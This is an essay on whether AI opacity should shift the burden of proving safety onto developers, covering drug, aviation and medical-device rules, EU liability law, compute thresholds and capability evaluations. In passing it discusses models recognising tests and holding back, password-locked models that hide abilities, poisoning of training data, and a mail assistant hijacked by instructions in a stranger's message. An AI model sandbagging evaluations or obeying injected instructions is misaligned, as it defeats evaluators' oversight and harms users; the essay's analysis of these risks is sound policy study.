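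So opacity doesn't explain why lithium needs approval and St John's wort doesn't. The stakes don't fully explain it either. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant that people took to lose weight, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. The supplement industry's hard lobbying for the 1994 law probably explains more of the difference. Lithium and St John's wort show that when a mechanism is unknown, legislators can either require approval before sale or allow sale until harm is shown. Ephedra suggests that regulators can be slow to act on a harmful product under the second rule.

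Drug trials also show what it takes for testing to replace inspection. Patients who know they are being treated often report feeling better, so researchers try to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who has the real drug. Testers of AI models would similarly like to keep a model from detecting that it is being tested, but this is becoming harder. Besides, the harm from most side effects, though sometimes terrible, doesn't spread from patient to patient, and regulators can withdraw a drug when a rare side effect emerges.

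### Whether the stakes do all the work

Critics can reply that the argument no longer depends on opacity. If a program could release a deadly virus, people would want its maker to show that it was safe even if every line of its code were readable. On this view, the burden of proof depends on how severe the harm could be, so an advocate who calls a system dangerous doesn't also need to call it opaque.

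This seems right about what triggers the burden, but opacity can make the same burden much harder to meet. A dam above a town might have floodgates controlled by either a 200-line program or a trained network. Either could drown people, so the operator must show that whichever one it uses is safe. Engineers can work through the program line by line and prove that it never opens the gates fully while the river is above a certain level. For the network, they would need to simulate many floods and would still have to hope that the next real one resembled the simulations. A regulator could therefore reasonably license the program and refuse the network, even if their test records were equally clean.

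The operator could add a few lines of readable code that block any dangerous command to the gates. The operator would then have an inability argument for the network, and its opacity would no longer matter much. This works because the dangerous commands are easy to list, whereas nobody has such a list for a frontier model that writes software and gives advice on biology.

Inspection can also take a lot of work, so a readable system has an advantage only where somebody has the resources to inspect it. The team that proved the core of the seL4 operating system correct in 2009 spent about 20 person-years on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, nobody will prove much about a program with tens of millions of lines, even though people can read any line of it.

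The answer to the critics therefore depends on how hard it is to show that an opaque model is safe, and that could change. Better tools for reading weights would not reduce a frontier model's possible harms, and its developer would still have to show that it was safe, but might be able to do so without running 300 billion trials.

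## A burden on every opaque system, with evidence scaled to the danger

An advocate of the argument from opacity can agree that makers of spam filters must show their filters are safe, but hold that they need only a little evidence. On this view, every developer of an opaque system owes some evidence of safety, and owes more when the system could do more harm. The argument still applies to spam filters, as its critics say, but that may no longer be absurd.

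### A presumption that covers recommenders

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022, revised 2023), El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues ask regulators to adopt a "presumption of non-compliance". Regulators would assume, even without evidence, that a large model breaks the law, for example on data protection or discrimination. Its developer could sell it only after independent, well-funded agencies had certified it, as in the aircraft and drug industries. El-Mhamdi and colleagues don't exempt recommenders. They count YouTube's recommendations among the dangers, and think that recommending content and targeting advertisements are probably the most lucrative uses of large models.

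They base this on mathematical limits that apply to any learning algorithm, not on opacity, which they mention only in the sense of corporate secrecy. Training consists largely of averaging, because at each step the algorithm combines the weight changes computed from different users' data. They argue that if no algorithm can compute such an average securely, none can train a large model securely.

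One of these limits concerns poisoning, in which dishonest users supply data meant to corrupt the model. Suppose that *f* of *N* users are dishonest and that each user contributes a vector of length at most Δ. Let *N* − *f* users send the same vector, −Δ*u*, and let the other *f* send its opposite, Δ*u*. The algorithm can't tell whether the unusual vectors come from the poisoners or from honest people with unusual data, in which case the poisoners are hiding in the majority. The true average of the honest users differs between the two cases by 2*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*). Whatever answer the algorithm gives, it must therefore be wrong in at least one case by at least

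*f*Δ/(*N* − *f*)

The other limit concerns privacy. Training is "differentially private" if removing one person's data would barely change the result. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives a lower bound on the squared error of a differentially private average. For *d* parameters and *N* users, the bound grows roughly as *d*²/*N*², so they conclude that an accurate private model needs far fewer parameters than users. The largest models have trillions of parameters, and there are only about eight billion people. A filter like Burrell's, with 1,899 word weights and a million users, doesn't have this problem, because *d*²/*N*² is only about 0.000004.

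These results are weaker than they look, because both add up errors over all the weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues calculate that one poisoner per thousand users can force a squared error of about a million in a model with a trillion parameters. That is an error of about 0.001 per weight, compared with about 1 for a typical entry in a user's vector. A small error in a well-chosen direction, repeated at every step of training, might still do serious damage, but the theorem doesn't show that it would.

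The spam-filter objection mostly doesn't apply to this argument. The theorems would hold equally for a model whose every weight was labelled, so they don't depend on opacity. Models are vulnerable when they have many parameters and learn from users who disagree with one another. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can resist poisoning when most users are honest and supply enough similar data. People largely agree about which messages are spam, campaign emails aside, but disagree about almost everything a recommender learns from. Gmail's filter is somewhere in between, since spammers can open accounts and report their own mail as legitimate.

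But an advocate who argues this way has given up the argument from opacity and chosen a presumption that is very hard to rebut. If accurate large models can't be secure, their developers can pass certification only by making them less accurate. That wouldn't trouble El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who also call for a moratorium on deploying such models at scale, but it is a much heavier burden than one a spam filter could easily meet.

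### A safety case for a spam filter

Under the milder version, every opaque system would need a safety case, but a weak system's would probably be short. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the kinds of argument that one could contain. An inability argument, in the paper's strict sense, claims that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone published its weights and removed every restriction on it. A control argument claims only that it couldn't do so under the restrictions its developer has imposed. The paper compares the first to believing that a robber won't steal a diamond because he is an infant, and the second to believing it because he is in jail.

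Imagine a filter that reads a message and returns a number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.9, the mail system moves the message to the spam folder. By a catastrophe, Clymer and colleagues mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The provider could argue as follows:

1. The filter returns one number per message. Whatever its weights are, it can't write a computer virus or explain how to grow a real one.
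2. Only one program receives the number, and all that program can do is choose a folder. The filter can't send, forward or delete mail, or connect to another computer.
3. The worst it can do is put messages in the wrong folder. Users can still open the spam folder, and the provider can restore the previous version of the filter.
4. Retraining changes the weights but none of these facts. If the provider changes what the filter returns, or what the mail system does with the number, it must write a new case.

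None of these steps depends on what any weight means. The first step is an inability argument, because it would still hold if someone published the filter. Spammers could then test their messages on it until one got through, but that would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. Someone could also retrain the published network for another purpose, but a network small enough to check every message would be a poor starting point when much better models are free to download.

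The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, which concern the filter's permissions. If the provider let the filter delete mail permanently, a faulty update could destroy every user's correspondence. If the provider replaced the filter with an assistant that could answer mail, a stranger could send a message with instructions for the assistant to follow.

A frontier model would need a longer safety case than a spam filter, even if it only returned the same number. It would pose no more danger to the mail system, but someone who stole its weights could use them for something else. Clymer and colleagues therefore make secure weights a condition of any control argument, so the provider would also have to explain how it protects them.

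If the developer wanted to release the frontier model for general use by arguing that it couldn't cause a catastrophe, the case would be longer still. It would rest on tests that use safer stand-in tasks, and the developer would have to defend the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart question. Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to show that the model fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations, and to argue that it won't acquire the dangerous abilities while in use. They think this argument can work for a weak model such as GPT-2, released in 2019, but expect it to fail by the time AI systems can automate half of all cognitive work, because such systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

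The case for a recommender would be of medium length. A recommender can only show posts that already exist, so steps like the first two would rule out most ways of causing a catastrophe. But the third would fail, since the choice of posts may do serious harm, and the company would have to test for that. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a study in which YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos but searches for "climate manipulation" returned mostly unscientific ones, so a tester who tried only the obvious phrases would have passed the system.

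### How aviation sorts its software

Aviation has scaled evidence to danger for decades. American and European regulators accept a standard for airborne software called DO-178C, published in 2011. Engineers first work out how the failure of a piece of software would affect the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet, such as tracing each requirement to the code that implements it.

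| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew and perhaps some injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Once the authority agrees that software belongs at Level E, the standard requires nothing more. The developer's only burden is to show that nothing dangerous depends on the program, much as the provider did in steps 2 and 3 of the spam filter's case. Aviation regulators can therefore apply the same system to flight controls and seat-back games without making either requirement look absurd.

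The levels don't depend on opacity, however. A program that anyone can read gets the same level as a neural network doing the same job. This is more sensible than the advocate's rule, which requires evidence only for opaque systems. Taken literally, her rule would require a safety case for a spam filter but not for a readable program that controls a dam's floodgates.

Opacity matters at the higher levels because DO-178C relies on people being able to read the code. Suppose a program applies an aircraft's brakes if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has closed the throttle. At Level A, the tests must show that each of these conditions can change the outcome by itself. A neural network's code consists mostly of multiplication and addition, with few conditions to test, so a handful of inputs might satisfy the requirement yet reveal almost nothing about how the network behaves. An opaque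 program can therefore reach Level E as easily as any other, but at Level A its developer needs another kind of evidence.

Frontier models pose a problem even earlier, when somebody has to choose the level. Engineers can say what happens if a braking program fails because they know everything it is connected to. The worst effect of a general-purpose model depends on abilities its developer may not have discovered and uses nobody has thought of. A regulator who scales the evidence to the danger therefore has to decide what to do about systems whose danger is unknown.

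### Medical devices and the way out of the strictest class

Since 1976, American law has divided medical devices into three classes and put unknown products in the strictest. Class I contains simple devices such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers devices that the FDA thinks it can make safe enough with special rules, such as performance standards. Class III devices need premarket approval, usually supported by clinical trials. A new device can generally join Class I or II if it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market in that class. Otherwise it falls into Class III automatically, however harmless it may be.

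The default was therefore a response to ignorance, as the default for opaque systems would be, and it covered harmless devices for the same reason. In 1997 Congress added an exception, the De Novo route, which lets the FDA place a novel device in Class I or II if the rules for that class give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. At first a company could use the route only after applying for clearance as an equivalent device and being turned down, but Congress removed that step in 2012. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, later devices of the same kind can claim equivalence to the first, so the first company bears most of the burden for all of them.

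The route works for opaque software too. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor having to interpret them. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. The program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 89.5 per cent of the rest. The FDA could judge these figures without knowing how the program reached its answers.

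But such a program is a much easier case than a frontier model. It answers one question about one kind of photograph, so 900 patients can be a fair sample of its use. The De Novo route is also expensive. The standard fee in the 2025 fiscal year was $162,235, with a three-quarters discount for small businesses, and the company still had to pay for its study. If a default is going to cover every unfamiliar system, including spam filters, it will need a much cheaper way out.

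### Liability when the harm has already happened

Legislators can instead let people use an opaque system and ease the burden of proof on anyone it injures. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, does this for products, including software, that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity, or something similar, makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that what she has to prove is at least likely. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

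In the text published by the Council of the EU, the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give machine learning as an example of complex technology. They do not require a claimant to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. They also note that courts often demand a high degree of probability. If a court normally requires 90 per cent and the claimant's evidence makes a defect 60 per cent likely, she would ordinarily lose. But if the court finds that the product's complexity makes the defect too difficult for her to prove, it presumes the defect and the manufacturer has to rebut that presumption.

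Of these rules, this one comes closest to treating opacity itself as a reason to shift the burden, but it shifts the burden only partway. According to the recitals, the aim is to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and a claimant who shows only that a model is opaque will lose. Lawyers expect the effect to be larger in practice, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that the presumptions might significantly erode the principle that claimants must prove their case.

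Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, showed the difficulty for victims by working through imagined accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They assumed that the manufacturer cooperated and handed over its documents, training data and logs. Even then, an expert could struggle to show that a defect had caused the harm, because the model had learned correlations from data and nobody could follow its reasoning. They concluded that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. Disclosure, which the directive also requires, helps with secrecy but does not make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

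Opacity can also help the manufacturer. Under the directive, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. A developer might use this defence for a flaw in a model with a trillion weights, although countries may remove it for some types of product.

The directive has few alarming consequences for spam filters. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A filter that hides a job offer causes none of these. Recommenders are more exposed to liability because of claims that they harm young people's mental health, but it isn't settled whether every online feed counts as a product. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability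 Regime* explains that the directive covers software supplied as a service but not a genuine service, and that the EU's Court of Justice still needs to rule on the line between them.

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have reached further. It was meant to help people who claimed that an AI system had harmed them through someone's fault, whatever the type of damage. As the Future of Life Institute (2023) noted, the proposal covered all AI systems regardless of risk, so it would have included the filter that hid the job offer. The claimant would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

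The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, for the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

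Liability works best for harms that money can compensate and that leave a victim able to sue. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company that owes more than it is worth will not pay in full. Scaling the burden to the danger therefore seems to require evidence of safety before release for the worst harms, even if liability is enough for ordinary ones.

### What a universal burden would cost

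There are many opaque systems. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosts more than two million models. If regulators spent only one hour on each, they would need about 1,200 full-time reviewers for a year. Many of these models are near copies of one another and hardly anyone uses them, but a rule for every opaque system would still cover them unless it explicitly exempted them.

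The burden would be heavier for small developers. A large mail provider could write the four-step case in an afternoon, while a volunteer who maintains a free filter might give up when she learned that she needed permission. Large firms can also turn strict rules to their advantage. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the worry that large companies may use demands for differential privacy to exclude competitors that lack the staff to handle them. The Product Liability Directive makes some allowance for this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. It also lets a manufacturer agree not to reclaim damages from a small company that supplied software for its product, although an injured person can still sue either of them.

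Paperwork may also give false assurance. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its compilers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades, and that the work had become a documentation exercise. Clymer and colleagues say he proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that would direct attention to what might go wrong. They recommend reviewing both kinds together, with outside experts writing the risk case.

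A universal burden could make this habit worse. A reviewer who finds that nearly all her cases are about harmless filters will get used to approving them, and may read the first case about a dangerous system the same way. Commissioning a risk case for each filter would keep her alert, but would also double the work on systems that hardly need any.

The lighter the burden becomes, the less it resembles a default of treating systems as unsafe until shown to be safe. In the earlier example, withholding a good filter is ten times as bad as releasing a bad one, so a filter should go into use if the chance that it is good exceeds about 9 per cent. An established provider's new filter would pass that test even if the provider submitted no evidence about it, so the regulator would approve a filter that she formally presumed to be unsafe.

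The short case would still have some value because it records what the filter is permitted to do. If the provider later wanted the filter to delete mail or reply to it, the old case would lapse and someone would have to reassess the filter's safety. This is a useful check against harmless software gradually becoming dangerous, but a register of permissions could provide the same check without presuming that any software is unsafe.

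Regulators would probably also tire of reading the same page from every maker of a mail filter. The obvious remedy is to accept one case for all filters that can only choose a folder, much as the FDA exempts most Class I devices from review. But the maker of an exempt filter would no longer have to show anything before people use it, even though the filter is as opaque as before.

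## Tying the burden to capability thresholds

An advocate can also excuse spam filters altogether by attaching the safety burden to ability. Below a capability threshold, people may use a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Above the threshold, the developer must first show that it is safe. If C(*x*) means that *x* is above the threshold, the rule is

C(*x*) → B(*x*)

which doesn't mention opacity. A program that can only label email falls below any plausible threshold, however hard its weights are to read.

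The hard part is telling which models are above the threshold. Legislators mostly use training compute, which is easy to count. Developers' own safety policies are based mainly on what a model can do in tests.

### Laws that count operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, so the developer bears the burden of proof about the classification. If the model is still classified as posing systemic risk, the developer must test it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw it later.

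*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft of the code of practice that accompanies the Act. Under the draft, developers would say in advance when inadequate safeguards would lead them to stop. Under the final code, published in July 2025, a developer that signs up also sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report is much like a safety case, but signing the code is voluntary and the developer decides whether to release the model.

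California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain that the law lets companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later legislation.

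New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, closely follows California's law. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's law and adds independent audits.

| Law | Models above the line | Main duties | Proof of safety before release? |
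|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents | No, but the developer must assess the risks |
| California's SB 53 | General-purpose models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | No, disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | No, disclosure |
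| Illinois's SB 315 | Modelled on California's | Disclosure and independent audits | No, disclosure and audit |

The tenfold gap between the European and American lines matters in practice. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

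so the model is above the European line and below California's.

### How the European rules exclude spam filters

The AI Act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so the Commission had to say which models those are. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest, as a rough test, that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The guidelines also give examples of models that pass the compute test but fall outside the category because they do only a narrow range of tasks, such as models built to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather.

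The most useful example is the speech transcription model, which satisfies both parts of the rough test because it is large and produces text, but can only write down what someone has said. The Commission considers the range of things a model can do as well as its size and the form of its output.

A spam filter falls outside the category on every count. A large recommender is a closer case. Zhai and colleagues compared the computation behind their biggest models with GPT-3's, which was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. But a recommender only ranks existing posts, so it falls outside the category however much computation its training uses. An advocate of regulation can therefore accept that recommenders are as opaque as chatbots and still defend treating them differently in law, which the critics said was impossible.

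An advocate would still need to justify using generality as the dividing line. The chess model seems harmless because nothing it can output would hurt anyone, and generality is only a rough guide to whether a model's outputs could cause harm. Exempting narrow models would also exempt some that are much more worrying than a chess program.

### A bill that would require permission

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which comes much closer to treating AI as unsafe until shown to be safe. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the sponsors' summary defines advanced AI as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. All work on such systems would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company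 would need a charter from the department to build or sell them.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The burden would therefore begin before there was a model to test. Its weight would depend on the department's rules, especially on how sure officials had to be before giving approval.

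If the bill defines advanced AI by the compute figure alone, it could cover recommender systems, a problem the European guidelines avoid. A recommender that starts from GPT-3's level and uses four times as much computation each year, as Meta's advertising model recently did, would pass 10²⁵ operations in about two and a half years. Its owner would then need federal approval for a system that ranks advertisements. Some people would welcome that, but it is an odd result for a bill about superintelligence. Requiring that a system also be general would prevent it.

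The bill would also ban superintelligence outright, though its sponsors have changed how they define it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in early September, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Three weeks later, Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quoted a definition that requires a system to exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording could arguably have covered models already on sale. Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

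Another Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, shows how a law can withhold permission to deploy a model without requiring proof that the model is safe. Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, though the Secretary of Energy could replace this with a new definition if Congress approved. The text on Congress.wiki bars a company from deploying a model unless the company has met the bill's other duties, which include handing over detailed information about the model's training and design. The fine is at least $1 million a day. The bill therefore imposes a burden of production with a severe penalty, and a developer could meet that burden even with evidence that its model was dangerous.

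The Sanders and Casar bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and the Los Angeles Times's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Authorisation above a compute threshold remains a proposal.

### The case for compute

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so more likely to be dangerous. Compute is also easy to measure and hard to reduce without making the model worse, and outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

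A regulator who knows roughly how many chips a developer has, and how long it used them, can tell whether the number of operations it declares is plausible. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them busy 40 per cent of the time. Together they perform an average of 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

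Compute also has an advantage when models are opaque, because people can count the operations used to produce a model without understanding it, and the model can't change the count by behaving well.

The number of models is manageable too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. There are more now, but a regulator can still look at each of them, which would be impossible with the two million models on Hugging Face.

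Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. They don't claim that it measures risk well, and they advise against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. On that view, 10²⁵ FLOP is a good reason to require tests, but not to presume that the model is unsafe.

### The case against compute

Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support rules based on compute thresholds. Small models now regularly outperform much larger ones released a year or two earlier. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

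Parameter counts make this example look stronger than it is. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama, the better model, had about 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters but used nearly a fifth of its compute. Better data and methods presumably explain the large gap that remains.

Such improvements allow models below a fixed compute threshold to become more capable over time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer can do with 10²⁵ FLOP what took 10²⁶ a little over two years earlier. A legislature therefore has to keep lowering the threshold if it wants to track a fixed level of ability, but has to raise it if it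 only wants to watch the leading developers, because they keep using more compute.

Developers have also found ways to make a model more capable after training. One is to let it do more work on each question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, found that on problems a small model sometimes got right, extra computation at the time of answering could be worth more than making the model 14 times larger. The simplest method is to try repeatedly. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and someone can check the results, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability

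1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 18 per cent in ten attempts and about 87 per cent in a hundred. A hacker can check whether an attack has worked, so he can keep trying until one does. The training compute is the same whether he makes one attempt or a hundred.

Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in 2025 with about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. One of the resulting models had only 7 billion parameters and took less than 10²⁴ FLOP in total to train. It solved 55.5 per cent of the problems from a hard American mathematics competition, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent.

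The AI Act counts the computation used to generate training examples, but this barely raises the total. If each of the 800,000 examples was 5,000 tokens long, generating them took only about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The first version of New York's RAISE Act directly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, but even that would probably have missed DeepSeek's small models.

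The distilled model was good at mathematics and much weaker at other tasks, so it cannot replace a frontier model. But someone planning a particular kind of attack may need only one skill.

### Biological models below the line

Models that design molecules or genomes are the hardest case for compute thresholds. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fifth of the European threshold and a fiftieth of California's. Because it generates DNA sequences rather than language, images or video, it probably doesn't meet the Commission's test for a general-purpose model either.

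In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and Evo's developers, worried about misuse, had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But the weights are public, so someone with suitable data might be able to restore what was left out by training the models further.

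Much smaller models can also be dangerous. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) reported changing the scoring in a program for finding medicines so that it rewarded toxicity. In less than six hours the program generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and some new ones that it predicted would be more toxic. No proposed compute threshold would cover this program.

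To turn a list of toxic molecules into a weapon, an attacker would have to make the substance, keep it stable and spread it without poisoning himself. A general model that could guide him through those steps might help him more than any list, so a general threshold may still cover the more dangerous kind of assistance. But if the reason for the rule is how much harm a model could do, it is hard to defend a rule that presumes every large chatbot unsafe and exempts a model that designs toxins.

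President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to fix this by requiring developers to report on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³. Evo 2 would have been well above the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold was sensible, but it relied on regulators singling out a subject that people fear, because the amount of compute used gives no reason to treat biology differently from chess.

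Raman and colleagues object more broadly that capability thresholds draw attention to catastrophes such as bioweapons, and away from specialised tools and slower harms such as large-scale discrimination or the decline of democratic norms. On this view, a recommender that made a whole country angrier would escape scrutiny because ranking posts doesn't look like an advanced ability. The threshold can still answer the spam-filter objection, but it can't be relied on to cover harms of this kind.

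### Measuring ability directly

If compute is a rough guide, regulators could tie the burden of showing safety to what a model can do. Companies already have policies of this kind. Raman and colleagues recount that in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. The April 2025 version tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels for each. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so safeguards must also be in place during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws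 in many well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI's handling of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is an example from near the top of this scale. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company classified Astra on September 1 as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began to release the model, first to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

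To its credit, OpenAI tightened its controls without waiting for certainty. Crossing the highest threshold changed the conditions for releasing Astra but did not prevent its use, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met those conditions. A law could keep the same thresholds but have someone else make that judgement.

Raman and colleagues call ability an imperfect proxy for risk. A model that can write a dangerous program does more harm if anyone can use it anonymously than if only 50 vetted researchers can. Some experts would therefore define the threshold by risk, meaning the probability and size of harm. But evaluators can at least test ability, while risk estimates for rare or unprecedented disasters, as Raman and colleagues point out, tend to span such a wide range that they may not give a clear line.

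### Opacity comes back in the tests

Nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it can break into a well-defended network, so evaluators have to test it. A capability threshold seemed to avoid the problem of opacity because it isn't defined in terms of it, but opacity still affects how evaluators apply the threshold.

Tests can show that a model is above a capability threshold much more easily than they can show that it is below. If a model breaks into the network, it has the ability to do so, even if nobody understands how it works. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the evaluators may also have given it the wrong tools or too few attempts, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

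Suppose the chance that a model is above the threshold is *a*, and that the tests reveal a dangerous ability with probability *q* when it is there. Suppose also that models below the threshold always fail. After a failure, the chance that the model is above the threshold anyway is

*a*(1 − *q*) / [*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)]

If *a* is 30 per cent, this comes to about 2 per cent when *q* is 95 per cent and about 15 per cent when *q* is 60 per cent. To know which figure is right, a regulator has to know how reliably the tests bring out hidden abilities, and she can't check that by looking inside the model either.

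Researchers can measure *q* indirectly by deliberately hiding an ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. This is encouraging for evaluators, who can usually retrain a model before testing it. But they need someone to demonstrate the task, which is impossible for an attack that no human has thought of.

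The regulator also has to decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive. If she must show that a model is above the threshold before the burden applies, opaque models near the threshold are presumed safe, and the worse the tests are, the more models are presumed safe. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, it carries a burden of proof even when the model is harmless. The rule C(*x*) → B(*x*) doesn't settle who has to show whether C(*x*) is true, so anyone who proposes a capability threshold needs a further rule that does.

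### Can a margin or a precaution solve the problem?

One answer is to set the threshold below the level that is dangerous. Raman and colleagues recommend this margin of safety and would rather have "good, not perfect" thresholds than wait for exact ones. The Sanders and Casar bill partly takes this approach. According to Roll Call, it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions.

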